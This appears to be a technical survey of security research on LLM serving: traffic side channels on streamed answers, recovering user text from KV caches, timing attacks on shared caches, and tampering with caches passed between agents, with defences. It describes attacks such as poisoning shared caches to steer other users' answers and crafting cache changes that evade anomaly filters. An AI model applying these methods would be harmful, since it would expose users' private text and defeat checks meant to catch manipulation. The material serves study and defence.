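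Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested this with 50 medical questions that the attacker knew in advance. Even with every token padded to the same size, their classifier picked the right question about 80% of the time for one drafting method, BiLD, and 40% to 50% for another, LADE. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. These figures come from runs where the models' answers varied little. When the answers varied more, accuracy dropped to about 30% for BiLD and 20% for LADE.

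Without padding, the attack identified 78% of the questions from packet sizes over a real connection of more than 1,500 miles. An earlier method that used only timing identified 14%, or 6% when the researchers simulated a busy server. Packet size is more reliable than timing because a busy server or network delays packets without changing how many tokens the model accepts.

The attack was much more accurate when the attacker knew the exact list of questions. When users rephrased the questions, accuracy without padding fell to at most 19% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for a third method, REST, which drafts from a store of old conversations.

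### What the defences remove and cost

The first three rows of the table come from McDonald and Bar Or's yes-or-no test, where guessing scores about 50%. The other rows come from Wei and colleagues' test of 50 questions with LADE, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

| Defence | Attack's score without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding, GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | some extra data |
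| Batches of 5 tokens, GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in small jumps |
| Injected fake packets, GPT-4o mini | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | 65.6% | 3.6% | 5 times the token data |
| Batches of 20 decoding steps | about 65% | 9.2% | longer waits between pieces of text |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | 65.6% | 3.2% | up to 230 times the token data |

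GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or examined, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. On one Grok model, fake packets reduced the score of the attack based on packet sizes from 90% to 72%. Batching doesn't help everywhere, since the attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which already sent about four tokens at a time.

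Random padding leaves some information because the randomness partly averages out. If a service adds between 0 and 48 bytes to each of $n$ packets, an observer can subtract the average of 24 bytes per packet. The typical error in the total is then

$$48\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}}$$

or 240 bytes for 300 packets. Three hundred tokens of English have about 1,350 characters, so the observer can still estimate the length of the answer to within about a fifth. Padding each packet to the same fixed size avoids this, provided that the size is large enough for the longest group of tokens.

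The 230-fold increase from fixed padding overstates the extra traffic, because Wei and colleagues counted only the bytes of the tokens. In Bouazizi's measurements, a streamed token took about 420 bytes with its labels. Padding the text in a message of that size to 1,024 bytes would make the message roughly three and a half times as large, while adding 24 random bytes would make it only about 6% larger. Even the larger increase is small in absolute terms for a text chat, though a provider with hundreds of millions of users would notice it.

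Batching adds little data but delays the text. In one set of 2026 measurements, packets from the small models typically arrived 19 to 52 milliseconds apart. If each packet carries the output of one step, a batch of 20 steps would arrive every 0.4 to 1 second. Many readers would accept that delay in a written chat, but it might be too long for a voice assistant that needs to start speaking immediately.

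Defences that hide only one feature of the traffic have a poor record in other settings. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes how researchers repeatedly broke schemes for hiding which website a person visits, often by using a feature the scheme had not disguised. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate can in theory remove the differences in traffic, but for web traffic it more than doubled the bandwidth used.

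### Which providers changed what

McDonald and Bar Or informed the providers in June 2025 and published in November, after several had responded. Their attack results on the 28 models all predate these fixes.

| Provider | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | field of random length in streamed answers | August 2025 |
| xAI | fix of unspecified type | August 2025 |
| Mistral | fix of unspecified type | September 2025 |
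| Microsoft | field of random length, for models on Azure | October 2025 |

Some other providers declined to make changes, and some never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, which McDonald and Bar Or think was probably for efficiency or smoother display. The two researchers judge that, with random padding, the attack is probably no longer a practical risk using current methods, though a better classifier could change that.

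Protection can also differ between products from the same company. Zhang and colleagues found that the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined grouping with padding and sent packets of several thousand bytes, while the same companies' APIs sent about two tokens per packet without padding. This conflicts with the August date for OpenAI's fix, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues captured the traffic before then.

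### Measurements from 2026 and the traffic of agents

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. A classifier identified the answering model in about 96% of cases. It could distinguish two models built on the same base, because further training had changed how one of them wrote. Using only the traffic from the answers, it also sorted the questions into six categories, such as programming or summarising, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

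The models tested were small and ran on the researchers' own server, which sent each piece of text separately and without padding. The results therefore show what an unprotected service leaks in 2026, but not how much OpenAI's or Microsoft's services still leak after their fixes.

The same researchers also studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, bug fixing and bargaining. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model but not the messages between agents. A classifier identified the kind of task correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the observer saw only one agent's traffic, the classifier was still right 67% of the time if all the agents talked to each other and 78% if a central planner coordinated them.

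Padding would be less effective here than for a chat. After the researchers removed all information about sizes, the pattern of calls to the model still revealed the task in 54% to 59% of cases, because these patterns differ between tasks such as reviewing a contract and negotiating a price. But they also depend on how the team is organised. A classifier trained on one arrangement was right 83% of the time when tested on the same arrangement, and only 52% of the time when tested on the other.

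All the agents used the same model on one machine, so real traffic would be noisier. But a real observer would also see the addresses that the agents contact, which TLS does not hide and which Pouryousef and colleagues withheld from their observer. The personal assistant in Bouazizi's tests connected to a total of 28 destinations across all runs, and an address that belongs to an airline or a clinic can reveal the task by itself.

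Traffic can also reveal which agent program someone is using. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers how companies could use this to find agents that employees have installed without permission. It cites AgentPrint, a system that recognises agents from encrypted traffic with an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.866 out of 1. A company would have to record network traffic and train a classifier for each agent and provider. The classifier would give only a probability, and wouldn't identify the employee or the program on their computer. If it also inferred topics, the company would come close to monitoring what its employees discuss.

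## Recovering a user's text from a transferred cache

Attacks on streamed answers rely on sizes and timing because TLS hides the content. Inside a data centre, the same conversation also exists as a KV cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers almost always store caches and send them between machines unencrypted. It also shows that someone who obtains a cache can often recover the user's text word for word.

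### Why caches travel

A server reads a whole prompt at once, which keeps its processors busy with arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Memory speed limits this second step because the server must fetch all the weights and the cache from memory for each token. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers therefore split the two jobs between machines. In the earlier example, the machine that reads the contract must then send its 655 MB cache to the machine that writes the answer. Providers also move caches to cheaper storage when the graphics processors run short of memory.

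Providers also reuse caches between requests. If two prompts begin with the same tokens, their cache entries for those tokens are the same, so the server only has to compute the rest. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that users' own text made up only 8.8% of the prompts in a dataset of questions about web passages. The rest was instructions and retrieved passages, which many requests can share. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the first token of the answer took up to 14 times as long to arrive without sharing.

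To find a match, common serving software cuts each prompt into blocks and computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each one:

$$h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{tokens in block } j)$$

The input to each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that nothing in the hash formula identifies the customer. So one customer's request can match a block that another customer's request created.

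The third, newer reason is that some systems let agents pass each other their caches instead of written messages, a method researchers call latent communication. This saves the sender from writing a message and the receiver from reading one. Liu (2026) adds in *Beyond Tokens* that a single token conveys at most about 17 bits, while the internal vector from which the model chose it has room for more than 40,000, including information about the alternative tokens and how likely each one was.

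### How one agent continues from another's cache

Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, describe the procedure for two agents, A and B, that run the same model.

1. Agent A reads its prompt and works on the task. It ends up with keys and values for every token it has read or written.
2. Agent B reads its own standing instructions, which gives it a short cache of $n_B$ tokens.
3. In every layer, the software puts A's keys after B's keys, and A's values after B's values:

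$$K = [K_B; K_A], \qquad V = [V_B; V_A]$$

4. Keys also encode each token's position, as a rotation whose angle grows with the position. A's tokens started at position 1, which now belongs to B's instructions, so the software rotates A's keys further, as if they started at position $n_B + 1$.
5. Agent B writes its next token as usual. It compares its query with all the keys in the joined cache and so draws on A's text without having read it.

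The result is close but not identical to what B would have computed from the text, because A processed the tokens without B's instructions before them. In another system, LatentMAS, the sender also reasons for some steps without choosing tokens, feeding its last internal vector back in as the next input. The cache entries from those steps never had any corresponding text.

A cache entry can carry information about earlier text as well as its own token. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes a cache that kept the entries for a passage but left out those for the earlier part of the prompt, which contained a family name. A model reusing this cache could occasionally reproduce the name. Cutting the private part out of a cache therefore doesn't reliably remove the private information.

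### Translating between different models

This procedure fails if the agents run different models. Another model may have more layers or shorter vectors, and even in a model of the same shape the numbers would have different meanings. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) trains a translator for a particular pair of models. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) explains how it works. Both models first read the same text. For each token and layer, C2C puts the two models' keys side by side, and a small neural network computes a correction from them. Learned weights scale each correction, and a learned switch turns it off in layers where it doesn't help. The receiver adds the scaled correction to its own keys. A second network does the same for the values.

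For two small models with 1.1 billion parameters in total, the C2C translator is 956 MB, over 40% of the models' combined size at two bytes per weight. Latent Cache Flow processes keys and values together and compresses them into a much shorter vector, reducing the translator to 39 MB, or 13 MB if it works on only nine layers. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the receiver's average accuracy was 23.6% alone, 29.1% with C2C and 31.3% with the 13 MB translator.

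Agents usually need to communicate because they have read different things, but C2C doesn't work in that case. An extension called LCF-X condenses the sender's whole cache into one summary for each key-value head, which the receiver can use regardless of what it has read. In a test, two copies of a small model each received half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 25.3% of the time with LCF-X and 20.5% with the best text messages. It produced its first token after 48 ms with LCF-X, compared with 410 ms with text.

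However, Rossi and colleagues trained LCF-X on questions of this kind, while the models that exchanged text had no such training. A model that read all the paragraphs itself got only 16.8% exactly right, so part of the gain probably comes from learning the expected form of the answers rather than from better communication.

### When a relayed cache helps

The claimed gains for agents that share a model are large. Jin and colleagues report that their system was 12.0% to 16.5% more accurate than a single agent and used a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of teams that exchanged text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) cites an improvement of 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points over text for LatentMAS, and about a fourfold speedup.

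The researchers also found that sending whole caches doesn't scale. On every task where three agents had each read at least 40,000 tokens, their combined caches left the receiver too little room to answer. In the researchers' method, CacheBack, the receiver sends its question to the other agents, and each one returns only the cache positions that the question's tokens attend to most. With a quarter of the positions, accuracy on 50 research questions was 55.3%, compared with 40.7% for text messages, and the median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds.

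A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the cache's content. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether it did in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. If the content matters, accuracy should fall.

In one set of tests, the answers depended on pairs of random strings that only the sender knew. With the right cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that lacked the relevant pairs, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing among four options. In the other set, the receiver could solve the problems alone. Three Qwen3 models did as well with the wrong cache as with the right one, to within 2.8 points, which is the gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points,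 but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver needed a well-formed cache but it made little difference which one.

C2C's released translator carried no detectable private facts, even when the receiver needed them. A third system, KVComm, sends only some layers and carried few. Relaying caches therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the sender has information the receiver lacks and both run the same model. The first set of tests matters most for security because it shows that a relayed cache can transmit private facts in full.

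### Inversion, collision and injection

Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who has both the cache and the model's weights. A cloud operator may have both, even if the computation runs in isolated hardware, because providers keep large caches outside that hardware. If the model is public, the attacker only needs access to the cache storage.

The first attack, inversion, computes the input back from the cache. In the first layer, the model multiplies a token's input vector $x$ by a table of weights $W$ to get the value $v$. If the table is square and invertible, the attacker can reverse this:

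$$v = xW \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = vW^{-1}$$

The attacker then looks up which token has that vector. This recovered nearly all the text from LLaMA-7B, an older model. Most newer models have fewer key-value heads to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, so many different inputs would fit the same value, and the attack failed. The attack did work on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of its tables, but that model also reduces its input four to one, so the explanation looks incomplete. Inversion failed in deeper layers of every model because the input there already mixes information from many tokens.

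The collision attack instead runs the model forwards on guessed text. Suppose the attacker has recovered "The tenant shall pay" and wants the next token. They run the model on that text followed by each candidate token, and measure the distance between the resulting cache entry and the stolen one. The correct token gives a much smaller distance than the wrong ones, whose distances are all similar. The attack tests the most likely candidates first, in batches of 256, and accepts a candidate whose distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. The cache of any single layer is enough. On one model, testing only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary preserved 96% of the attack's score and reduced the average time per layer from 5.1 to 2.2 seconds.

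An early mistake is costly because the attacker tests all later tokens after the wrong text. If the right token is the $r$-th candidate tested, the chance of finding it is

$$P = (1-f)^{r-1}\,s$$

where $f$ is the chance of accepting a wrong candidate and $s$ the chance of accepting the right one. With $f = 0.13\%$, $r = 64$ and $s$ close to 1, $P$ is about 92%. At that rate, a 50-token passage would come out without a mistake less than 2% of the time. An attacker who can submit prompts and see the resulting caches can measure typical distances and choose a better threshold, which made recovery nearly perfect.

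In the third attack, injection, the attacker appends to the stolen cache an instruction to repeat the earlier text, then lets the model continue. Agent B used agent A's cache through the same operation, so a cache that an agent can use is also open to this attack. Injection needs the complete cache and recovers the gist of the text better than its exact wording.

The scores below measure similarity in meaning to the original text. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones less than 0.1.

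| Attack | Needed besides the weights | LLaMA-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | first layer's cache | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Collision, fixed threshold | any one layer's cache | 0.45–0.77 | 0.65–0.87 |
| Collision, tuned threshold | the same, plus caches of the attacker's own prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Injection | all layers' caches | 0.77 | 0.62 |

An attacker can sometimes recover the text without the exact weights. When the target was a fine-tuned model and the attacker had only the public base model, tuned collision scored 0.89 on the first layer but 0.26 on a middle layer. When the attacker had only the weights of a separately trained model, all the attacks failed. Keeping weights secret therefore helps against outsiders, but not against an operator who runs the model.

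### KV-Cloak and the attack that broke it

Encryption is the obvious defence. In Luo and colleagues' test, the standard cipher AES took 3.0 seconds per gigabyte of cache, almost as long as the 3.4 seconds needed to compute the cache. Encrypting the contract's cache would add about two seconds.

Their alternative, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cache with matrix arithmetic. It takes a block of, say, 16 tokens and arranges their keys as a matrix $K$ with one row per token, then computes

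$$K' = SP(K+A)M$$

The matrix $A$ adds large numbers as a marker, $P$ shuffles the rows, and $S$ and $M$ mix the rows and columns. $S$, $M$ and $A$ are secrets that stay the same, while $P$ is new and random for every block. The provider uses the secrets and the marker to undo everything except the shuffling, which doesn't matter because the keys themselves encode the positions. The values go through the same process.

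KV-Cloak took only 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, partly because the provider can build $M$ into the model's weights in advance. The models' accuracy on two benchmarks hardly changed. All three attacks recovered text that was no closer to the user's than unrelated text was.

The security depends on the shuffling. If $P$ never changed, an attacker could submit chosen prompts, compare the scrambled results and solve for the secrets. With random shuffling, the attacker would have to consider $16!$ (about 21 trillion) possible orders.

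In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues, in *When Shuffling Fails*, described a way around this. Their attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token many times. In the first layer, all 16 rows of values are then identical, and shuffling them changes nothing except the position of the marker. That leaves 16 possible results instead of 21 trillion. Subtracting one result from another cancels the token's values and leaves

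$$C_i - C_j = (s_i - s_j)a^{T}$$

where $a$ is the marker and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are columns of $S$. From these differences and the known token, the attacker can calculate all the secrets. Each block shows one of the 16 results at random, so it takes about 54 blocks on average to see them all. A prompt of 2,048 tokens was long enough in all 100 trials.

Since KV-Cloak reuses its secrets, the attacker can then unscramble other users' blocks and look up each row in a list of every token's first-layer values. This recovered every token in every complete block, for 3,000 real prompts and 11 models. The attack didn't recover the order of tokens within a block. A language model that tried to restore the order put only 29% of the tokens in the right position and got one prompt out of 602 entirely right.

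The unordered tokens can still reveal private information. When the attacker knew the surrounding text and had 100 candidates for a password, card number or name, the attack picked the right one 97.5% of the time. The attacker must be able to read their own scrambled caches and the victim's, and both must be scrambled with the same secrets. After those secrets changed, the attack recovered only 0.4% of tokens until it was recalibrated, which restored full recovery. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw.

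Yi and colleagues propose returning to encryption. Their system, VeilKV, also detects tampering and ties each private cache to its owner. For prompts of up to 767 tokens, VeilKV took 103 to 555 ms to protect a cache and 37 to 494 ms to restore it. KV-Cloak took about 33 ms and about 51 ms, respectively. The times include copying data between the GPU and the CPU. A well-engineered version of VeilKV should be much faster, since one core of a current server CPU can encrypt several gigabytes per second.

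### How response time reveals cached text

An ordinary customer who cannot read a shared cache can still use it to test guesses about other people's prompts. Suppose a medical assistant starts every prompt with the same template, followed by the patient's name and condition. The attacker sends the template with a guessed name. If another user's prompt with that name is still in the cache, the server has less to compute, so the first token arrives sooner. The attacker can then keep the name and start guessing the condition.

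*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested three published attacks on SGLang, serving software that can match prompts token by token. EarlyBird, which guesses one token from a list of 467, succeeded for 92% of targets on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 33% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6% on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger models leak more because a cache match saves them more time. InputSnatch, which had to find both a name and a condition from lists of 500 each, succeeded for 59%, 34% and 0% of targets on the same models. OptiLeak sends guesses in batches and observes which is answered first, because the server prioritizes the best cache match. It recovered 68% to 82% of the sensitive tokens, with up to 10,000 guesses per token.

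Conditions on a real service may be less favourable for an attacker. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the time difference grows with the length of the shared beginning, but that waiting times hide it under heavy load. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) measures the signal by dividing the difference between average response times by their variability, and allows for cases where the sign reverses and a match looks slower.

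Luo and colleagues consider timing attacks impractical when the software matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, because the attacker must guess an entire block at once. This is a good argument for arbitrary text, but it is much weaker for a fixed template with one missing name, since the attacker already knows most of the block.

### Separate caches or selective sharing

The simplest defence is to include a customer's identity or a secret value in the hash, so that requests from different customers never match. This stops the attack whatever the text contains, but the server has to process common instructions again for each customer. In Yan and Zhang's test with the Llama model, a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while one with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many.

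Selective sharing is meant to keep most of that capacity. SafeKV isolates prompts that a classifier flags as sensitive. CachePrune is more precise because a detector marks private words, such as names and account numbers, and the server shares only the segments between them. The detector marked 2.3% of user-written text, and the first token arrived up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing.

Both methods depend on recognising what is private. If the detector misses a name, the name leaks as before. A detector for names and numbers would also miss a contract clause whose terms are confidential. Even if the detector misses nothing, the shared words may reveal the private ones, although Wu and colleagues found that such an attack recovered the exact private text in only 2.2% of cases. *KV-Repurpose* also notes that a segment's cache can carry traces of private words that came before it. CachePrune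 favours segments that depend little on the surrounding text, which should reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Yan and Zhang's own defence, Mirage, shares the cache but hides the time saved. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive beginning. The system answers the first at normal speed, but from the second on, it delays the whole answer as if nothing had been cached. Mirage keeps a separate count for each verified account, so an attacker with several hundred accounts would apparently get several hundred undelayed guesses.

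| Defence | Highest success rate of the three attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | none |
| Separate cache for each customer | 1.0% | first token 44–46% later on the DeepSeek model |
| SafeKV | 2.0% | no sharing for prompts classified as sensitive |
| Mirage | 0.4% | first token after 418 ms instead of 150 ms, for suspected attacks |

Separate caches are safer for confidential work because they don't depend on a classifier or on recognising an attacker. A provider can still share the cache of instructions it wrote, as long as those instructions come before any customer's text.

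### Should a cache count as plaintext?

Providers should assume that anyone who holds a cache and the matching weights also holds the text. Scrambling the cache is not a substitute for encrypting it. The provider should encrypt caches in storage and on the links between its machines, and apply the same access rules and deletion dates as for the prompts. If a customer's contract must be deleted after 30 days, the cache made from it must be deleted then too. Encryption alone won't stop timing attacks, because the server decrypts the cache when it finds a match, so the provider also needs to keep customers' caches separate.

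Liu points out that people can't read latent messages, which makes it difficult to check what one agent has told another. A filter that searches plaintext messages for names or card numbers would find nothing in a cache, even though the receiving model could use them. CacheBack partly addresses this problem. Rossi and colleagues normally send the selected positions as vectors, but they can also send those that came from a document as token IDs, which made the messages 75 times smaller. Anyone with the tokenizer can turn those IDs back into text and inspect it before the message is sent.

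## Tampering with a cache passed between agents

An attacker who can alter a cache, not just read it, can change what the receiving agent does. The sender may be malicious, or someone may modify the cache in transit. With some serving software, even an ordinary customer can make the server store a misleading cache that other customers then use.

### A team with one malicious specialist

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied teams in which each agent knows only part of the evidence, using 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark for group decisions. Every specialist agent received some shared facts, and each remaining fact went to only one specialist. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short written statement and its KV cache, which covered its whole prompt plus five steps of reasoning without tokens, as in LatentMAS. In the text version, the coordinator received only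 the statements.

Without an attack, the coordinator answered 22 HiddenBench questions correctly with caches and 15 with text, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The evidence is stronger on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, where it scored 45.0% with caches and 24.4% with text. But the comparison favours caches, because they carry all of a specialist's evidence and the text statements only summarise it. A single agent that read all the HiddenBench evidence as text scored 27.7%, between the two teams' scores on that benchmark.

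Brito and Baquero then made one specialist per question malicious. It either argued for a wrong answer or altered the cache entries from its five reasoning steps, leaving the rest of its cache intact. Multiplying cache entries by eight has no direct equivalent in text, so the text tests used rough substitutes that changed the written statement.

| What the malicious specialist did | Correct answers with caches | Correct answers with text |
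|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| Argued for a chosen wrong answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| Replaced the entries with random numbers | 0% | 29.2% |
| Multiplied the entries by eight | 0% | 30.8% |
| Reversed the sign of the entries | 35.4% | 27.7% |

(The clean cache score is one question lower than before because it comes from a separate run.)

The cache channel was less robust than text. Five corrupted steps from one specialist reduced the whole team's score to zero, and no change to a statement had a similar effect. The size of the gap is uncertain because the text team scored higher under every attack than without one. The substitutes were probably weak, and differences of three to six questions may be noise. The lying specialist's effect on the cache team could also be due to chance (p = 0.15), although the coordinator chose the liar's answer on 27 of the 65 questions.

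Multiplying the keys probably causes the collapse by distorting the coordinator's attention. A token's share of attention is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its relevance score. Multiplying a key by eight multiplies the score by eight, so a token with a score of 2 goes from a weight of $e^{2} \approx 7$ to $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, and receives almost all of the coordinator's attention.

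### Filters and how attackers evade them

One version of the system had a verifier that read the specialists' statements and removed those it distrusted, along with their caches. It removed 33 of the 65 lying specialists but also 89 of the 188 honest ones, so it did little better than chance. When the malicious specialist corrupted its cache and sent a plausible statement, the team with the verifier still scored only 14% to 15%.

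A second filter measured the caches themselves and removed any specialist whose keys were more than 1.25 times as large as was typical of the others. The coordinator then answered from the remaining caches. The filter caught every specialist that had used random numbers or multiplied by eight, removed no honest ones, and brought the score back to 34–38%.

An attacker can evade this filter by keeping the altered entries at a normal size. Random numbers of normal size did no damage, but Brito and Baquero used the model's gradients to find normal-sized changes that made the correct answer less likely. The score fell to 7.7%, and the filter caught none of the 65 malicious specialists. Against an attacker who knew about it, a trained detector did no better than removing specialists at random. In this task, discarding unusual caches also risks removing an honest specialist whose cache looks unusual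 because only that specialist has seen the decisive fact.

The gradient attack is hard to carry out because it requires the model's weights and a new calculation for every question. Changes computed for a neighbouring question lowered the score only to 24.6%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, found changes to the cache that work on many questions. They ran a team of four agents on school mathematics problems, once normally and once with hostile text that led to a wrong answer. They subtracted one run's caches from the other's and extracted the main direction in which the hostile text had shifted the caches. Adding this direction to the cache that the planner sent in normal runs reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 43.4%, while adding random directions of the same strength left accuracy at 87.9% on average. Attacks of this kind kept 92% of their effect on new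 problems.

The resulting errors can look like ordinary mistakes. In a problem about a calorie limit, the normal run allowed part of a serving and answered 48 grams. The altered run assumed whole servings only, which the problem didn't say, and answered 0 grams.

A detector that looked for unusual sizes in each layer caught 85% of the weakest changes to keys and values and nearly all the stronger ones, with false alarms on about 4% of normal runs. However, these attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and Brito and Baquero's results suggest that an attacker who tried to evade it might succeed. Both attacks also require write access to caches inside a running system.

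### Planting a context in a shared cache

*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that needs no such access. The attacker only sends prompts to a service that shares caches between customers.

Suppose many customers include a company's refund policy in their prompts when they ask about it. The attacker sends the same policy with 32 carefully chosen tokens in front of it. The policy's cache entries will carry traces of those tokens, just as a reused passage could carry a family name from earlier in its prompt. If the server then reuses the entries for another customer, the model may give the attacker's answer, even though that customer's prompt contains nothing hostile.

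Ordinary cache sharing prevents this, because the victim's prompt would also have to begin with the attacker's 32 tokens. Some newer systems, such as CacheBlend and EPIC, instead reuse a segment wherever its text appears. They typically recompute 10% to 20% of its tokens to repair the mismatch with the new context.

The attacker chooses the 32 tokens by simulating the reuse on their own computer. A search program repeatedly swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that make the attacker's desired answer more likely. The search works best with a copy of the target's model. The attacker also has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, but not the exact wording. The attack still succeeded 94% of the time on rephrased questions.

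Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions from HotpotQA. Except where noted in the table, tampered entries made up 30% of the victim's context before any recomputation. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to recompute.

| Conditions | Victim received the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| No recomputation | 100% |
| 10% of reused tokens recomputed | 85–94% |
| 10% recomputed, tampered entries only 10% of the context | 53–71% |
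| 10% recomputed, 2,048 tokens of unrelated text before the question | 46–48% |
| 50% recomputed | 31–49% |
| 10% recomputed, attacker's tokens computed on Llama-3.1-8B but used against six other models | 9–46% |

These rates assume that the attacker's version is already in the cache, and getting it there may be the hardest part of the attack. Popular text probably has an honest entry already, and the server may delete the entry for rarely used text before anyone reuses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the attack most practical for moderately popular material, such as shared code files. The attacker can use response times to check whether a segment is in the cache, but the check may add an honest entry.

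Recomputing more of the reused tokens makes the attack less likely to succeed. With one method, recomputing 80% of them cut the attack's success rate to 11.5% but took three and a half times as much computation as recomputing 20%. Two existing defences that delete suspicious cache entries worked poorly, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after they had removed half the entries.

A simpler defense is to remove the conditions that the attack needs. A provider can restrict cache sharing to prompts whose whole beginning matches, or keep each customer's cache separate. It can also compute the cache of each shared document in advance, with no other text in front of it. Zhang and colleagues did not test any live services, but before publication they informed the founders of a startup that sells this kind of cache reuse.

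### Signatures and watermarks

A digital signature is a short code that a sender computes from some data and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single bit of the data makes the check fail. Brito and Baquero used an HMAC, a similar code that is computed and checked with one secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The HMAC covers the cache, the written statement, and the identities of the specialist, model and session, so nobody can pass off an old cache as a new one.

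The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, but it compared only descriptions of the caches, because the earlier runs had saved nothing else. Most of this result is therefore weaker evidence than a test on the caches themselves would be. In separate tests on real cache data, the check rejected a change to a single number. When the coordinator discarded a cache that failed the check and used the others, the HiddenBench score returned to 33.8%.

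Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, propose hiding a mark in the cache itself. A secret key determines 16 of the 128 dimensions in each layer and a pattern of plus and minus signs. The sender adds a small amount $\alpha$ to each chosen number $v$, with the sign $\sigma$ from the pattern:

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\sigma$$

To check the mark, the verifier multiplies each number by its sign again. Since $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives

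$$\sigma\tilde{v} = \sigma v + \alpha$$

The $\sigma v$ terms nearly cancel when averaged over many numbers, leaving $\alpha$. Without the key, nobody knows which numbers to examine or which signs to use. The mark didn't measurably affect the agents' accuracy.

Beheshti and Xu call the watermark fragile, meaning that tampering should destroy it. Their results only partly support this. The verifier accepted any cache with a detection score above 0.01. Unaltered caches averaged 0.307 and caches checked with the wrong key scored at most 0.007, so the watermark reliably exposes a cache replaced with a forgery. When the key also depended on the question, the verifier rejected 499 of 500 caches replayed from another question.

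The paper reports 100% detection for caches altered by an attack, which means that the verifier still found the watermark and would have accepted them. Adding a direction like the one Wang and colleagues extracted reduced the agents' accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4%, but the score fell only to 0.302. A threshold strict enough to catch this change would also reject some unaltered caches, which scored as low as 0.291. A stricter threshold would catch cruder changes, such as heavy noise in both keys and values, which reduced the score to 0.036. A signature or HMAC is clearly better for detecting changes in transit.

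The watermark's advantage is that it survives harmless changes. After compression to one byte per number, the score was still 0.296, whereas a signature on the original cache would no longer match. The watermark also lets an operator check earlier contributions at the end of a chain, since each agent adds entries to the cache without changing the existing ones. The planner's watermark was present at the last agent in all 500 normal runs. When the second agent ignored its input and made up a cache, the planner's watermark appeared in only three of 500 runs. Signing each agent's entries separately could support the same check, provided nobody had compressed them.

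The current version is slow. Adding the watermark to a 14-token cache took about 224 ms and checking it took 154 ms, and both times grow in proportion to the cache's length. At that rate, the 5,000-token contract would take about 80 seconds to mark and 55 seconds to check. Beheshti and Xu expect better code to reduce these times substantially.

Neither method shows that a cache is true or harmless. A malicious specialist can sign its own misleading cache, or leave its input unchanged and add misleading entries under a valid watermark. In HijackKV, the server computes the misleading cache itself, so it would sign that cache like any other.

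### Is readable text safer?

Liu argues that text is better for communication between organisations and wherever people need to find faults, audit decisions or review safety, while latent messages suit intermediate steps between closely connected agents. Experiments support the objection that readable text can also deceive. Brito and Baquero's verifier barely distinguished liars from honest specialists, even though it could read every statement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, hostile text in the planner's instructions reduced the team's accuracy from 87.0% to 21.3%.

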